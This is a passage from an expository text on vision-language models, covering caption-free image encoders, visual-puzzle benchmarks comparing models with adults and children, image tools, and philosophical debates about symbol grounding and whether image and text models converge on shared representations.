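| Questions that require reading text in a picture | 47.5% | 40.0% |
| Questions about documents and charts | 33.2% | 33.1% |
| Questions that require reasoning | 41.2% | 41.5% |

Captions made no difference to recognising ordinary object categories, but they helped a lot with car models. This may be because people who post a picture of a car often write its make and model, while two saloons from different makers may look nearly alike. By the same reasoning, captions should also have helped with flowers, but they did not, so this explanation is at best partial. A more capable text encoder did not make the captions more useful.

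Captions matter less at a much larger scale. In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) trained two families of encoders, with 1 billion to 7 billion weights, on the same 2 billion web pictures. The CLIP encoders learned from the pictures and their captions, and the Web-SSL encoders learned from the pictures alone. The researchers connected each encoder to the same language model and averaged its scores over 16 sets of questions. CLIP largely stopped improving beyond 3 billion weights, while Web-SSL kept improving and had the higher average from 5 billion weights upwards.

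Caption-trained encoders kept their advantage longest on questions about text and charts. At 2 billion weights, the caption-trained encoder scored 36.1 percent on these questions and the image-only one 26.8 percent. The gap closed only when an image-only encoder with 7 billion weights had processed 8 billion pictures, counting repeats. Fan and colleagues also raised the 2-billion-weight image-only encoder's score to 40.4 percent by training it on only the 1.3 percent of pictures that contain charts, tables or documents. This shows that the right pictures can make up for missing captions, but not that captions would be useless on such pictures, because the caption-trained encoder was not trained on the same selection.

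Learning from "images alone" still involves some language. Web pictures include many signs, labels and diagrams, which is why the image-only encoders improved at reading. The makers of the collection had also chosen pictures by matching captions against a long list of words and phrases. When Fan and colleagues trained image-only encoders on ImageNet instead, larger ones did no better than smaller ones.

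The best caption-trained encoders were still slightly ahead in 2025. SigLIP 2 averaged 56.3 percent on the same questions, and the best Web-SSL encoder averaged 55.2 percent. With more detailed pictures, they averaged 62.0 and 59.9 percent. SigLIP 2 had processed more than five times as many examples, so its lead is weak evidence that captions themselves help. The Web-SSL encoder was better than most caption-trained encoders at marking out the objects and surfaces in a scene. It scored 42.1 on this task, while a CLIP-style encoder trained on pictures from the same source scored 38.0.

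Classifying pictures from a typed list of labels still requires training on captions or similar text. An image-only encoder may give all pictures of dogs similar vectors, but nothing in its training connects those vectors with the word "dog". Web-SSL, an image-only encoder, could be used to answer questions only after Fan and colleagues had trained an adapter and a language model on pictures paired with text.

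## Visual puzzles that children solve and vision-language models miss

A language model connected to an image encoder can answer questions about pictures, so researchers can give it the kind of visual puzzle that children do. In *Vision language models are blind* (2024), Pooyan Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues asked leading models similar questions, such as whether two circles overlapped or how many times two lines crossed. The models often got these wrong, even though they did well on tests that need far more knowledge.

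In *Baby Vision* (January 2026), Chen, Xie and colleagues compared models with adults and children on a wider range of puzzles. Their test, BabyVision, has 388 questions that depend much more on looking than on language or general knowledge.

### How BabyVision compares models with people

The researchers used textbooks for children under 12 and standard tests of visual development to choose 22 types of puzzle in four groups: telling similar shapes apart, following lines and paths, picturing objects in three dimensions, and completing patterns. They chose about 100 example pictures, searched the web for similar ones, and discarded those that contained a lot of text or required cultural knowledge, which left about 4,000 candidates. Annotators wrote a question, an answer and a worked solution for each suitable picture. Two experts then independently checked that the answer was unambiguous and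 came mainly from looking at the picture.

Sixteen adults, all with at least a bachelor's degree, answered every question and got 94.1 percent right. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 49.7 percent. The table shows some of the puzzle types.

| Puzzle | Adults | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the identical figures | 80.0% | 14.7% | 8.8% |
| Follow connecting lines | 89.5% | 13.2% | 31.6% |
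| Find the way through a maze | 95.0% | 30.0% | 15.0% |
| Count stacked blocks | 100% | 20.5% | 15.9% |
| Choose the view from another side | 93.8% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Continue a logical pattern | 100% | 67.9% | 67.9% |
| All 388 questions | 94.1% | 49.7% | 34.4% |

The models did best on puzzles that can be solved with a rule that is easy to put into words, such as the logical patterns. They did badly at comparing nearly identical shapes and at counting blocks, some of which were hidden behind others.

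The comparison with children is weaker. Twenty children in each of four age groups (3, 6, 10 and 12) had 45 minutes to answer a selection of 20 questions. Gemini was the only model that consistently beat the three-year-olds, and it was about 20 percentage points, or four questions, behind the six-year-olds. All the children came from one school, and a three-year-old may fail a puzzle by misunderstanding the instructions.

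*KidVis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap with 500 multiple-choice questions. Children aged six and seven scored 95.3 on average, compared with 67.3 for GPT-5 and 65.5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Both models were weakest at following lines and paths, scoring 48.0 and 50.7 respectively. Only three children took part, so their average is weak evidence of how children that age perform in general, but it does show that some of them find the questions easy.

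Wang and colleagues also report that larger models were not reliably better. The Qwen3-VL model with 8 billion weights scored 38.6 and the one with 30 billion scored 36.3, but with 500 questions, a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

### Losing track of a line

In one BabyVision question, three crossing lines connect a plastic cup, an old newspaper and an apple core to three coloured bins. The cup's line leads to the blue bin, the newspaper's to the yellow bin and the apple core's to the green bin. Gemini 3 Pro Preview matched the cup to the green bin and the apple core to the blue bin.

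In its written reasoning, the model traces the cup's line to the left, down the outside of the tangle, along the bottom and up to the green bin. Each step sounds reasonable, but where two lines cross, a phrase such as "goes left and then curves down" may fit both. A person can tell the lines apart because a line normally leaves a crossing in the direction it entered. The description omits that direction, so a reader can't tell from it that the model has switched lines. Gemini got the newspaper right by elimination, since only the yellow bin was left.

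Small errors add up quickly in a task like this. If a model takes the right branch 90 percent of the time and a line has seven crossings, the chance that it stays on the line throughout is

0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48.

Matching the three objects to the three bins at random would be right one time in six.

Chen and colleagues attribute such failures to a "verbalization bottleneck". They propose that models translate a picture into language before reasoning about it, and lose whatever language cannot express precisely, such as the exact curve of an edge. This fits the models' written reasoning, but the language model receives vectors from the encoder rather than a description in words, and vectors can encode angles that have no name. The written steps may also be a poor record of what the network computed. The bottleneck is therefore a hypothesis about how the language model uses the vectors.

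A training experiment gives it some support. The researchers had a version of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion weights attempt 1,400 similar puzzles, ten times each per round, and trained it to favour the reasoning that led to right answers. Its BabyVision score rose from 13.1 to 17.9 percent, but its score on lines and paths fell from 10.8 to 9.6 percent, a difference of about one question. Chen and colleagues suggest that this training mainly improves reasoning in words, which is little help in following a line. However, the score on rotated patterns, which should suit reasoning in words, also fell, from 40.0 to 26.7 percent. That type has only about ten questions, so neither fall means much by itself.

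### Where the detail could get lost

The image encoder may lose details needed to solve a puzzle. CLIP's encoder gives almost the same vector to some clearly different pictures, and Wang and colleagues suspect that cutting a picture into patches breaks up continuous lines. The language model may also fail to use details that the encoder keeps.

Researchers can distinguish between these explanations by leaving out the language model and reading the answer directly from the encoder's vectors. *Hidden in plain sight* (2025) describes such a comparison for tasks like judging depth and matching points between two pictures. The encoders alone did much better than the complete systems, which sometimes did little better than guessing. For those tasks, the language model was the weak part. The weak part could be different for following a line, which takes a series of steps that each depend on the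 one before.

A third explanation is that prior knowledge overrides the picture. KidVis tests this with altered animals, such as a cat with five legs, because a model can answer "four" for an ordinary cat without counting. Wang and colleagues report that models frequently gave the biologically normal answer. *Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) describes the same kind of error with familiar logos, such as an Adidas logo with a fourth stripe. Consistent answers of four for the altered cat would point to prior knowledge, because a model that perceived the legs poorly should sometimes answer three or six.

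Poor sight and prior knowledge can also work together. By Bayes' rule,

odds of five legs given the picture = odds before looking × strength of the evidence,

where the strength of the evidence is how many times likelier the model's impression of the picture would be if the cat had five legs. Suppose one cat picture in 10,000 shows five legs. If the evidence has a strength of 100, the odds are still about 100 to 1 against a fifth leg, and "four" is the sensible answer. If it has a strength of a million, they are about 100 to 1 in favour. A model may therefore fall back on what it knows because the encoder gave it only a faint impression of the extra leg. Testing the same model with an enlarged picture would help to tell whether this is happening.

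### Failing to see and failing to know

Some wrong answers about pictures have little to do with sight. Vo, Vazhentsev and colleagues (2026), in *Failing to See or Failing to Know?*, separated the two kinds of failure with factual questions, such as where the insect in a photograph lives. They took each model through these steps:

1. They replaced the picture with a white rectangle, and dropped the question if any model could still answer it.
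2. They asked whether the picture showed the correct subject, and then whether it showed each of three wrong ones. A model had to say yes once and no three times to count as recognising the subject.
3. They asked the factual question.
4. If the model recognised the subject but answered wrongly, they asked again and included the subject's name.

One model misidentified the Mukden Palace in Shenyang as the Forbidden City in Beijing. Another time, a model correctly identified a pale tussock moth but gave its origin as the east coast of North America, when it is native to Europe and Asia.

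The researchers tested four models with 7 to 12 billion weights. The table gives the lowest and highest share of questions for each kind of failure.

| Failure | Celebrities, landmarks, logos and paintings | Plants and animals |
|---|---|---|
| Did not recognise the subject | 9.2–22.7% | 6.4–26.4% |
| Recognised it, but needed the name to answer | 14.4–21.0% | 13.0–21.3% |
| Recognised it, but was wrong even with the name | 36.8–37.7% | 50.7–63.8% |

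Missing knowledge was usually the most common problem. The middle row is the most relevant to visual puzzles because it covers cases where the model recognised the subject and had the fact but could not connect the two. This agrees with the evidence that language models do not always use the information from the encoder.

The table probably understates recognition failures. The wrong subjects were chosen at random from the same broad group, so the wrong subject for a mammal could be any other mammal. A model that could tell a fox from a whale but not from a jackal would often pass the recognition step. The shares also come from small models answering factual questions, whereas BabyVision was designed to require almost no factual knowledge.

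### How fast the scores rose

BabyVision's January results soon went out of date. LLM Stats' *BabyVision*, a page that collects scores, lists 68.5 percent for Kimi K2.6, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. The model got about 122 of the 388 questions wrong, compared with about 195 for the best model in January and about 23 for adults.

In September, Rasheed, Kurpath and colleagues (2026), in *Hard Vision, Easy Vision*, tested GPT-6 Astra and five other leading models on 55 sets of tasks. The sets included BabyVision and the circles and lines from *Vision language models are blind*. The researchers report combined scores for groups of related tasks:

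| Task group | GPT-6 Astra | Best of the other five | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading text in pictures | 98.1 | 97.5 | 98.0 |
| Spatial reasoning in two dimensions | 96.0 | 89.1 | 95.8 |
| Spatial reasoning in three dimensions | 89.6 | 77.2 | 94.1 |
| Visual logic | 81.1 | 67.5 | 87.0 |
| Telling fine differences | 86.1 | 77.0 | 96.5 |
| Counting | 82.7 | 80.3 | 94.0 |

GPT-6 Astra matched people at reading and two-dimensional spatial reasoning. The largest gaps in the table are in counting and noticing fine differences, which were also hard for models in January. The figures for people come from separate tests with different participants, so differences of a point or two mean little.

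The cause of the rise is unclear because each new model differs from the last in size, training data and the way it reasons. Experiments by Chen and colleagues suggest that none of these was enough on its own. When the largest Qwen3-VL model reasoned before answering, its score rose from 19.5 to 22.2 percent. Among the reasoning versions, increasing the size from 8 billion to 235 billion weights raised the score from 13.1 to 22.2 percent. Training on similar puzzles added about five points. The questions have been public since January, and any lab can collect more puzzles of the same types, so some of the rise may reflect training on such puzzles rather than better visual ability in general.

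### Tools for looking again

Many models can now write and run short programs while working on a question. These programs let the models crop a picture, enlarge part of it, raise the contrast or draw guide lines on a copy, and then look at the result.

Vision-language models also make many mistakes on scientific images. Lau, Udumulla and colleagues (2026), in *VIALS*, collected 161 questions about images that biologists use in their work, such as gels, cell photographs and maps of DNA molecules. They kept a question only if independent experts agreed on the answer, either at once or after discussion. In August 2026 the researchers gave models only the image and the question, and the best two, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.7 Flash, answered 26.5 percent of the questions correctly.

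Most of the errors were in reading the image. Depending on the model, 83 to 93 percent involved miscounting, picking out the wrong value or feature, overlooking evidence or misunderstanding how the image represents things. Misapplied scientific principles accounted for at most 6.4 percent. Errors in reading an image are hard to separate from gaps in knowledge, though, because a person also has to learn how to read a gel.

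Artificial Analysis' *VIALS-AA* (2026) reports November results for newer models with image tools. Its score counts a question only if the model gets it right all three times. Gemini 4 Carbon scored 64 percent, GPT-6 Astra 63 percent and Claude Opus 5.5 61 percent. By the same measure, the best models in August had scored below 17 percent. Both the models and the tools had changed, so this comparison cannot show how much the tools helped.

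One of the questions concerns a gel, in which proteins of different weights travel different distances. The model has to find a faint spot numbered 22 and read its weight from a scale at the side. Claude Sonnet 5.5 enlarged the picture, measured the marks on the scale and calculated the weight at several heights. Its results fit the formula

weight ≈ 53.0 × e^(−0.0065 × (row − 159)),

where the row counts pixels from the top and the weight is in kilodaltons, a unit for large molecules. The printed number "22" is centred on row 159, which gives 53.0. The spot is centred on row 172, which gives 48.7. The correct range was 40 to 50, and the formula reaches 50 at about row 168, so the answer depended on about four pixels in a picture 409 pixels high.

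GPT-6 Astra made a copy of the image four times as large and used it to answer correctly. Enlarging an image spreads the same detail over more patches, although it adds no information. In an encoder with patches 16 pixels wide, the four-pixel detail that mattered would grow from a quarter of a patch's width to its full width.

Grok 4.7 looked at 20 images and still answered 50 to 70. It seems to have measured the printed number and its arrow instead of the spot. Looking more often did not guarantee a better score across the whole test either. Claude Sonnet 5.5 used tools 3.6 times as often as GPT-6.1 Sol but scored 60 percent, compared with 59 percent for GPT-6.1 Sol.

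### Inferring what the picture does not show

To understand a scene, people also infer things that are not visible in it. In *Humanity's Sixth Sense*, Guo, Gu and colleagues (2026) tried to test this ability separately from perception by rejecting any question that an enlarged crop of the picture would make easy. One question is about a beaker whose label is hidden but can be worked out from the evenly spaced numbers on the neighbouring beakers. Others are about whether a car would fit between two parked ones, or why someone in a video stops running after a bus.

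Twenty people answered the 522 questions and got 93.1 percent right. In October 2026, the best of 25 models, GPT-6 Astra, got 53.6 percent. A later ranking from Scale Labs puts Gemini 4 Argon first with 55.4 percent, but its lead over GPT-6 Astra is within the margin of error of about four points. When the researchers removed the pictures and videos, GPT-6 Astra's score fell to 6.6 percent, which shows that the questions are very hard to answer from general knowledge.

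These questions were new, so the results also help show whether models had improved only by practising older puzzles. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 23.5 percent, and the later Opus 5.5 scored 44.6 percent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 30.0 percent, well below GPT-6 Astra. Better visual perception, better reasoning or both must have contributed to the gains, in addition to any practice.

Guo and colleagues sorted 8,573 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 53 percent to errors of perception, such as misidentifying an object or misjudging its size, 41 percent to inferring things that are not visible, and 5 percent to faulty reasoning from correct observations. The test was meant to exclude errors of perception, but an inference often depends on an exact observation. For example, someone who misjudges the width of a gap can be wrong about whether a car fits.

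The share of errors attributed to perception may be too low. The researchers counted overlooked visual clues, which made up 21 percent of all errors, as failures of inference. Missing a visible clue could equally be called a failure of perception, which would raise perception's share from 53 to 74 percent. The low score therefore does not show that models are bad at inference once they have seen everything relevant.

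The same work compares models with and without tools on 388 of the questions. Claude Opus 5's score rose from 30.8 to 51.3 percent and Claude Fable 5.1's from 41.2 to 57.7 percent when they ran inside Claude Code, a program that lets a model work in many steps and use tools. Two models in OpenAI's Codex, a similar program, gained 4.9 and 7.5 percentage points. GPT-6 Astra had the best result with tools, at 59.3 percent.

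| Cause of error | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Mistaken object or role | 181 | 147 |
| Overlooked clue | 154 | 110 |
| Misjudged size or fit | 137 | 105 |
| Mistaken direction | 117 | 93 |
| Objects that overlap in the picture taken as lined up in depth | 102 | 101 |

The tools helped with detail but not with depth, because enlarging a flat picture does not show how far away things are. Looking again was probably not the only cause of the improvement, since the Claude models also wrote far more reasoning with tools, more than 42,000 tokens per question compared with about 3,000 without them. But increasing reasoning without tools had mixed effects. For example, GPT-6 Astra's score on questions about past events fell by 14 points between two of the higher reasoning settings.

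### Does the answer format matter?

A low puzzle score may partly reflect how a model has to answer. A child can trace a line with a finger, while a model usually has to report the result in words or numbers. It might find the odd figure in a grid but miscount the rows when reporting its position. Image classifiers had a similar problem with broken outlines. A linear probe recovered information from the networks that did not show in their labels.

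Chen and colleagues tested this objection by having image generators draw their answers to 280 of the puzzles. The best of the three, Nano Banana Pro, got 18.3 percent right on average, and none of them solved any maze or followed any connecting line correctly. The exact figure is uncertain, since people who checked one set of Nano Banana Pro's drawings accepted 26.8 percent. Drawing the answer evidently does not remove the difficulty. But the test is only partial, because an image generator may interpret a puzzle less accurately than a vision-language model, and a drawn path can fail because the drawing is imprecise.

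Multiple-choice questions can also make models look better than they are, because a model can rule out unlikely options or guess. If every KidVis question had four options, a model that could solve 56 percent of them and guessed on the rest would score 67 percent, as GPT-5 did. Guo and colleagues used open answers for this reason. When GPT-6 Astra was given no picture, the few questions it got right mostly had only two possible answers.

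The experiments with image tools are better evidence that answer format is not the whole explanation. With the tools, Claude Opus 5 gained 20.5 points on the same questions, with the same open answers and marking. Without them, it must have been missing something in the pictures or failing to work out what they implied, not just struggling to express what it saw.

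## Connecting words to what is seen

Grounding is the connection between a word and the things in the world it refers to. A system that uses a word well may still lack this connection. For example, a vision-language model can write fluently about cups and bins but match a cup to the wrong bin.

Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, compares a program that only manipulates symbols with someone trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written entirely in Chinese. Every entry explains unfamiliar characters with more unfamiliar characters. An adult might make progress by relying on a first language and knowledge of the world, as people who decipher ancient scripts do. Someone who had to learn a first language this way could never get started. Harnad argues that the program is in the second position, and that its output means something only because people interpret it.

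Harnad's solution is to tie some words to perception and define others in terms of those. To name a horse, a system needs a detector for features that reliably distinguish horses from anything it might confuse them with, such as donkeys. Harnad suggested that neural networks could learn these features from examples and corrections. Once "horse" and "stripes" each have a detector, "zebra" can mean a horse with stripes, and someone who has never seen a zebra can recognise one.

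This scheme depends on which features the detectors use. If the horse detector relies on the texture of a plain brown coat, it will fail on a zebra because of the stripes, but if it relies on the outline, it will still work.

### Learning from form alone

In *Climbing towards NLU* (2020), the linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argue that a language model cannot learn meaning from text alone. They define meaning as the relation between an expression and what a speaker intends to communicate with it. That intent usually concerns something outside language, but the training text contains only the expressions.

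Bender and Koller imagine two people stranded on separate islands who chat through an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable and learns to predict what each person will write, but it never sees the islands. One day it cuts the cable and impersonates one of them. It manages small talk well. Then the other person, chased by a bear, asks how to make a weapon out of some sticks, but the octopus doesn't know what bears or sticks are.

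This has not held up as a prediction about behaviour. Current language models give sensible advice about bears because people have written so much about them. But that doesn't refute Bender and Koller's claim, which is about meaning, since the models could produce good advice from patterns in the text.

Another of their examples is easier to test. A system learns from English text and from a large collection of photographs, with nothing to connect the two. Someone then shows it a picture and asks how many of the dogs are jumping. Li, Kementchedjhieva and Søgaard (2023), in *Implications of the Convergence of Language and Vision Model Geometries*, reply that the argument assumes the two halves of the system represent the world in unrelated ways. If a simple mapping could align the two representations with little or no supervision, the argument would fail.

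### Rotating pictures onto words

They looked for such a mapping, and published the full results with a fourth colleague as *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (2024). They paired 14 image models with 14 language models that had learned only from text. For each pair, they took these steps:

1. They chose 5,942 ImageNet categories outside the 1,000 that the image models had trained on, and averaged the image model's vectors for the pictures in each category.
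2. They averaged the language model's vectors for each category's name, as it appeared in Wikipedia sentences.
3. Using 70 percent of the categories, they found the rotation that brought the picture vectors closest to the word vectors.
4. They rotated the picture vectors of the remaining categories and checked which of 79,059 words and phrases lay nearest.

The rotation is the matrix R that minimises

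Σ ‖R × picture vector − word vector‖², subject to RᵀR = I.

The condition on R means it can turn or reflect the whole set of picture vectors but can't stretch it. The distances between categories stay the same, so the method works only if the two models already arrange the categories similarly.

Suppose an image model has apples at (1, 0), bananas at (0, 1) and lemons at (0.6, 0.8), and a language model has "apple" at (0, 1) and "banana" at (−1, 0). Rotating the image model's points a quarter turn anticlockwise moves apples and bananas onto the right words, and lemons to (−0.8, 0.6). If "lemon" is the nearest word to that point, the rotation correctly matches lemons to their word, even though only apples and bananas were used to choose it.

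The main score is the share of test categories whose name is among the 100 nearest words. The best pair of models scored 64.1 percent, compared with 0.15 percent for words picked at random. The right word was the nearest one for about 5 percent of categories, compared with 0.0015 percent by chance. A mapping that could use only word length and frequency scored 0.61 percent, so trivial patterns, such as common words naming commonly photographed things, explain little of the match.

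Accepting a match anywhere among the 100 nearest words is a lenient test. Li and colleagues found that the nearest 10 words tend to be synonyms or other forms of a word, while the nearest 100 cover a broad class of things. So for most categories, the mapping identifies the right kind of thing but not its exact name.

Larger language models matched better. The table gives approximate averages for the largest ResNet and the largest masked autoencoder, calculated from the researchers' results for groups of categories.

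| Language model | Weights | Match with ResNet | Match with masked autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Large | 0.3 billion | 46% | 37% |
| GPT-2 XL | 1.5 billion | 52% | 43% |
| LLaMA-2 | 13 billion | 63% | 52% |
| OPT | 30 billion | 64% | 56% |

These models also differ in their training text, but larger models did better within each family too. The size of the image model made less difference.

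The masked autoencoder's scores are lower but more informative, because it was trained only to fill in missing patches. The ResNet was trained on category labels, which might have made its vectors match English categories more closely.

Even so, people had sorted the pictures into categories before the researchers averaged them, so the result depended partly on human judgement. The mapping also needed labelled pairs. As few as 297 pairs gave results well above chance, but every method the researchers tried without pairs failed. The experiment shows that a weak connection between text and pictures is enough to link many words to pictures, but it doesn't refute Bender and Koller's example, which stipulated no connection between the text and the photographs.

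### Do image and text models converge?

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that this similarity will keep growing. They argue that pictures and text are different projections of the same world, and that networks trained on either are converging on the same statistical model of it. The name comes from Plato's story of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. One reason they give for the convergence is that fewer representations work well for many tasks than for a few, so models have fewer ways to differ as they become more general.

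They measured similarity without fitting a mapping. For each of 1,024 captioned Wikipedia pictures, they found the 10 most similar pictures according to an image model and the 10 most similar captions according to a language model. The score is

average over all pairs of (number of neighbours in both lists / 10).

If a picture of a harbour and its caption have two neighbours in common, that pair scores 0.2. The score expected by chance is about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to score higher, and so did better image models. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels (2025)* also reports that when people prefer one picture over another for a caption, the preferred picture tends to match the language model's vector for the caption better.

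The score for an image model paired with a language model depends heavily on the number of pictures. With only 1,024 to choose from, the nearest neighbour of a car may be almost any other vehicle, and both models will find it. In *Back into Plato's Cave*, Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) increased the collection to 15 million. The score for one such pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008, while pairs of image models and pairs of language models still scored between 0.35 and 0.62. With more pictures, an image model might pick out a car in the same pose, and a language model a caption about the same make of car.

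A score of 0.008 is still thousands of times higher than chance. But most of the surviving matches in the larger collections were near-duplicates that the researchers' filter had missed. When they instead set the number of neighbours to 1 percent of the collection's size, the score stayed stable. The models therefore agree about broad categories but disagree about what is most similar within them. Longer captions helped only up to about 100 to 250 words, so a lack of detail in the captions can't explain the whole gap.

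Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend when ranked by tests of reasoning and knowledge. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis (2026)* raises the separate problem that some measures of similarity increase with a network's size for purely statistical reasons. Correcting for this removed most of the evidence that the overall arrangements converge, but agreement about near neighbours remained.

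The trend may depend on the captions. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, tested 21 language models, including newer ones. With short, noisy Wikipedia captions, a model's score on a general-knowledge test correlated at 0.46 with how well it matched an image model. With careful descriptions written by people, the correlation was 0.66, and it was still 0.59 after the researchers cut those descriptions to a tenth of their length. Skill at arithmetic problems was not significantly related to the match, which makes sense if the shared structure consists of facts about what things are like. These results support the trend, but they come from sets of 1,024 pictures, so they don't answer the objection that the agreement is coarse.

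Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, asked whether the shared structure affects what models do. For each word, they calculated which small change to a language model's internal vectors would most increase its tendency to produce that word. They did the same for the labels of 19 image classifiers trained on labelled pictures and no text. They then used the names of nearly 600 categories to fit a rotation between the two kinds of model, and used it to map the changes for 120 other categories from one kind to the other.

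It worked in both directions for all 437 pairs of models. On average, a push taken from a language model raised the odds of the matching label about twentyfold relative to the others. On a logarithmic scale, that is 23 percent of the effect of the classifier's own push, and about two thirds of it also went to closely related categories, so this agreement was largely coarse too. Self-supervised image networks showed no such agreement, which suggests that labels mattered. Labels come from people who have already decided what counts as a separate kind of thing.

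### What a shared structure leaves open

Grey is equally similar to black and to white, and black and white are less similar to each other. Swapping the words "black" and "white" leaves these similarities unchanged, so they don't determine which word goes with which shade. Adding "snow is white" does, but only if something has already connected the word "snow" with snow.

Larger structures have fewer such symmetries, and the similarities may sometimes be enough to find the right pairing. Schnaus and colleagues (2025), cited by Koepke and colleagues, matched picture and text vectors without labelled pairs in collections of 100 categories, but nobody has done this for a whole language.

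Even a perfect match would not amount to reference. The philosopher Hilary Putnam imagined an ant that happens to trace a likeness of Winston Churchill in the sand. The ant has not drawn Churchill, because Churchill had nothing to do with how the lines were made. *The Concept of Representation in ML (2026)* makes a related objection to the Platonic hypothesis: convergence does not determine what a vector represents unless some further criterion fixes its content. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* accepts that different models share structure but argues that there is no reason to think they are approaching a single underlying reality. It points out that Huh and colleagues' mathematical argument assumes that pictures and text each record events without losing any information.

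Unlike the ant's drawing, the match between image and text models is not an accident. Cats caused the photographs of cats and also caused people to write about cats. Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, in *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2023), base reference on this kind of history. On their account, an internal state of a system refers to cats if it carries information about cats and the system acquired or kept it because carrying that information led to success. Similarly, hearts have the function of pumping blood because pumping helped earlier animals survive.

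Text can carry secondhand information about cats. Mollo and Millière think that training on human feedback can supply the required function, because people judge answers partly by whether they are true of the world. They are more cautious about training that only predicts the next word, which rewards a model for matching text. They also argue that neither pictures nor a body is necessary or sufficient for reference. If they are right, the rotation experiments are evidence that language models have picked up information about the world, but the rotations do not create reference.

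This account is plausible for a word like "cat", but "red" seems harder to grasp without sight. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (2019), Judy Kim, Giulia Elli and Marina Bedny tested what people blind from birth know about how animals look. Their 20 blind participants largely agreed with sighted people about size, shape and skin texture, but much less about colour. That is surprising if blind people learn by remembering descriptions, because sighted people found colour the easiest of these properties to describe. The pattern of answers suggests that the blind participants instead inferred an animal's appearance from what kind of animal it is and where it lives.

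A follow-up from Bedny's group, *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (2021), found that blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow. But both groups expected two bananas or two stop signs to be the same colour, thought two cars might well not be, and gave similar explanations. The blind participants had learned more from conversation about how colour works than about which colour goes with which object.

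People who cannot see still seem to refer to colours when they talk about them. So a speaker can refer to some properties without being able to detect them, which fits Harnad's idea that words can inherit their grounding from other words. This argument is weaker for language models, because someone who cannot see a banana has still peeled and eaten one, and has talked with sighted people who could correct mistakes. Huh and colleagues similarly note that touch could convey an object's shape but not its colour, which may limit how far two systems with different sensors can converge.

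### When a word and its detector part ways

Once a system has a detector, it matters which features the detector uses. Suppose a vision-language model's use of "cat" depends on an encoder that responds mainly to cat fur. The model and a person will agree about ordinary photographs, where cats and their fur nearly always appear together. They will disagree about a cat with elephant skin, and perhaps about a cushion covered in imitation cat fur.

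This suggests an argument that grounding needs human-like features:

1. A word refers to whatever its detector picks out.
2. A detector of cat fur and a person's ability to recognise cats pick out different things, even if no ordinary photograph reveals the difference.
3. The model's word "cat" therefore refers to something other than cats, such as things with a certain kind of fur.
4. To use the word as people do, the model needs to recognise cats by the features that people use.

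The argument's weak point is its opening premise, which leaves no room for mistakes. If someone mistakes a fox for a cat at dusk, we don't conclude that their word "cat" means "cat, or fox at dusk". Any account of reference has to distinguish what a detector is meant to detect from what happens to trigger it.

Mollo and Millière look to the learning history for an answer, but in this case it does not clearly provide one. If every cat in the training pictures had fur, training rewarded the model equally for responding to cats and for responding to fur. Philosophers have long had the same problem with frogs, which snap at small dark moving things. A frog's brain state could be about flies or just small dark moving things, since tracking either would have fed the frog's ancestors equally well.

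There is some reason to think that "cat" refers to the animal when a classifier learned the word from labels. The people who wrote the labels were naming the animal, and would have labelled a hairless cat "cat" too. It seems fair to say that the model's word refers to the same thing as theirs, and that the model is wrong about the elephant-skinned cat. This argument doesn't apply to a network that learned from pictures alone, because it had no labels.

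Harnad's own account doesn't support the demand for human-like features either. He requires features that separate a category from the alternatives the system has met, and he calls the result provisional. By that standard, a fur detector grounds "cat" well enough until the system meets a cat with elephant skin and has to learn better features.

### Do the features have to be familiar?

People do not all use the same features to recognise things. Someone with red-green colour blindness may find strawberries among leaves by their shape and shine, while other people look for red, but they all mean the same fruit by "strawberry". A blind person may recognise a cat by its purr and the feel of its fur. Even sighted people looking at the same altered pictures share only some of their mistakes.

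Putnam admitted that he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, but argued that his two words still referred to different trees, because other speakers could tell them apart and he was willing to defer to them. If he is right, an individual speaker may not need to know any distinguishing features to refer to a kind of tree.

These cases count against requiring a model to use one particular set of cues. But people who rely on different cues can usually settle a disagreement. A child who thinks that all cats are furry will accept a hairless cat after an explanation, and from then on will look for something other than fur. A classifier with fixed weights cannot adjust in this way. Vision-language models can take instructions, but Gavrikov and colleagues found that telling them which cue to use changed their answers only a little. So far, models seem less able to defer to others when interpreting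 images than when using words.

A feature that no person uses might also be good enough. A laboratory can identify a cat from its DNA, which nobody can see, and the word "cat" still means the same thing there. If anything, the DNA test is the better detector, because it would also correctly identify a cat with elephant skin.

Buckner takes this possibility seriously for science. Quine thought that people start with an inborn sense of similarity, which a maturing science gradually replaces with the properties its most successful theories use. Networks that predict how proteins fold may already rely on properties that nobody can grasp intuitively. On this view, requiring a machine to use human-like features could rule out better ones.

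The comparison with DNA also shows a flaw in many of the features that image classifiers use. A cat's DNA stays the same when the light changes or someone shaves the cat, whereas a tiny change to the pixels can reverse a non-robust feature. Physical objects can cause such failures too. Buckner describes patterned glasses that made a face-recognition system identify a 40-year-old man as the actress Milla Jovovich 87 percent of the time, because the feature behind the label no longer tracked her.

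A feature has to keep picking out the right objects when things that people consider irrelevant change, but it does not have to be human-like to do this. This is difficult because measuring a picture cannot show which changes people consider irrelevant. Whether a cat with elephant skin is still a cat, for example, depends on how people use the word. Human-like features are therefore a useful safeguard, because they tend to succeed and fail in the same unusual cases as people's judgements. This matters most when a person and a machine have to act on the same word, such as when someone asks a robot to feed the cat.

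### Learning by acting

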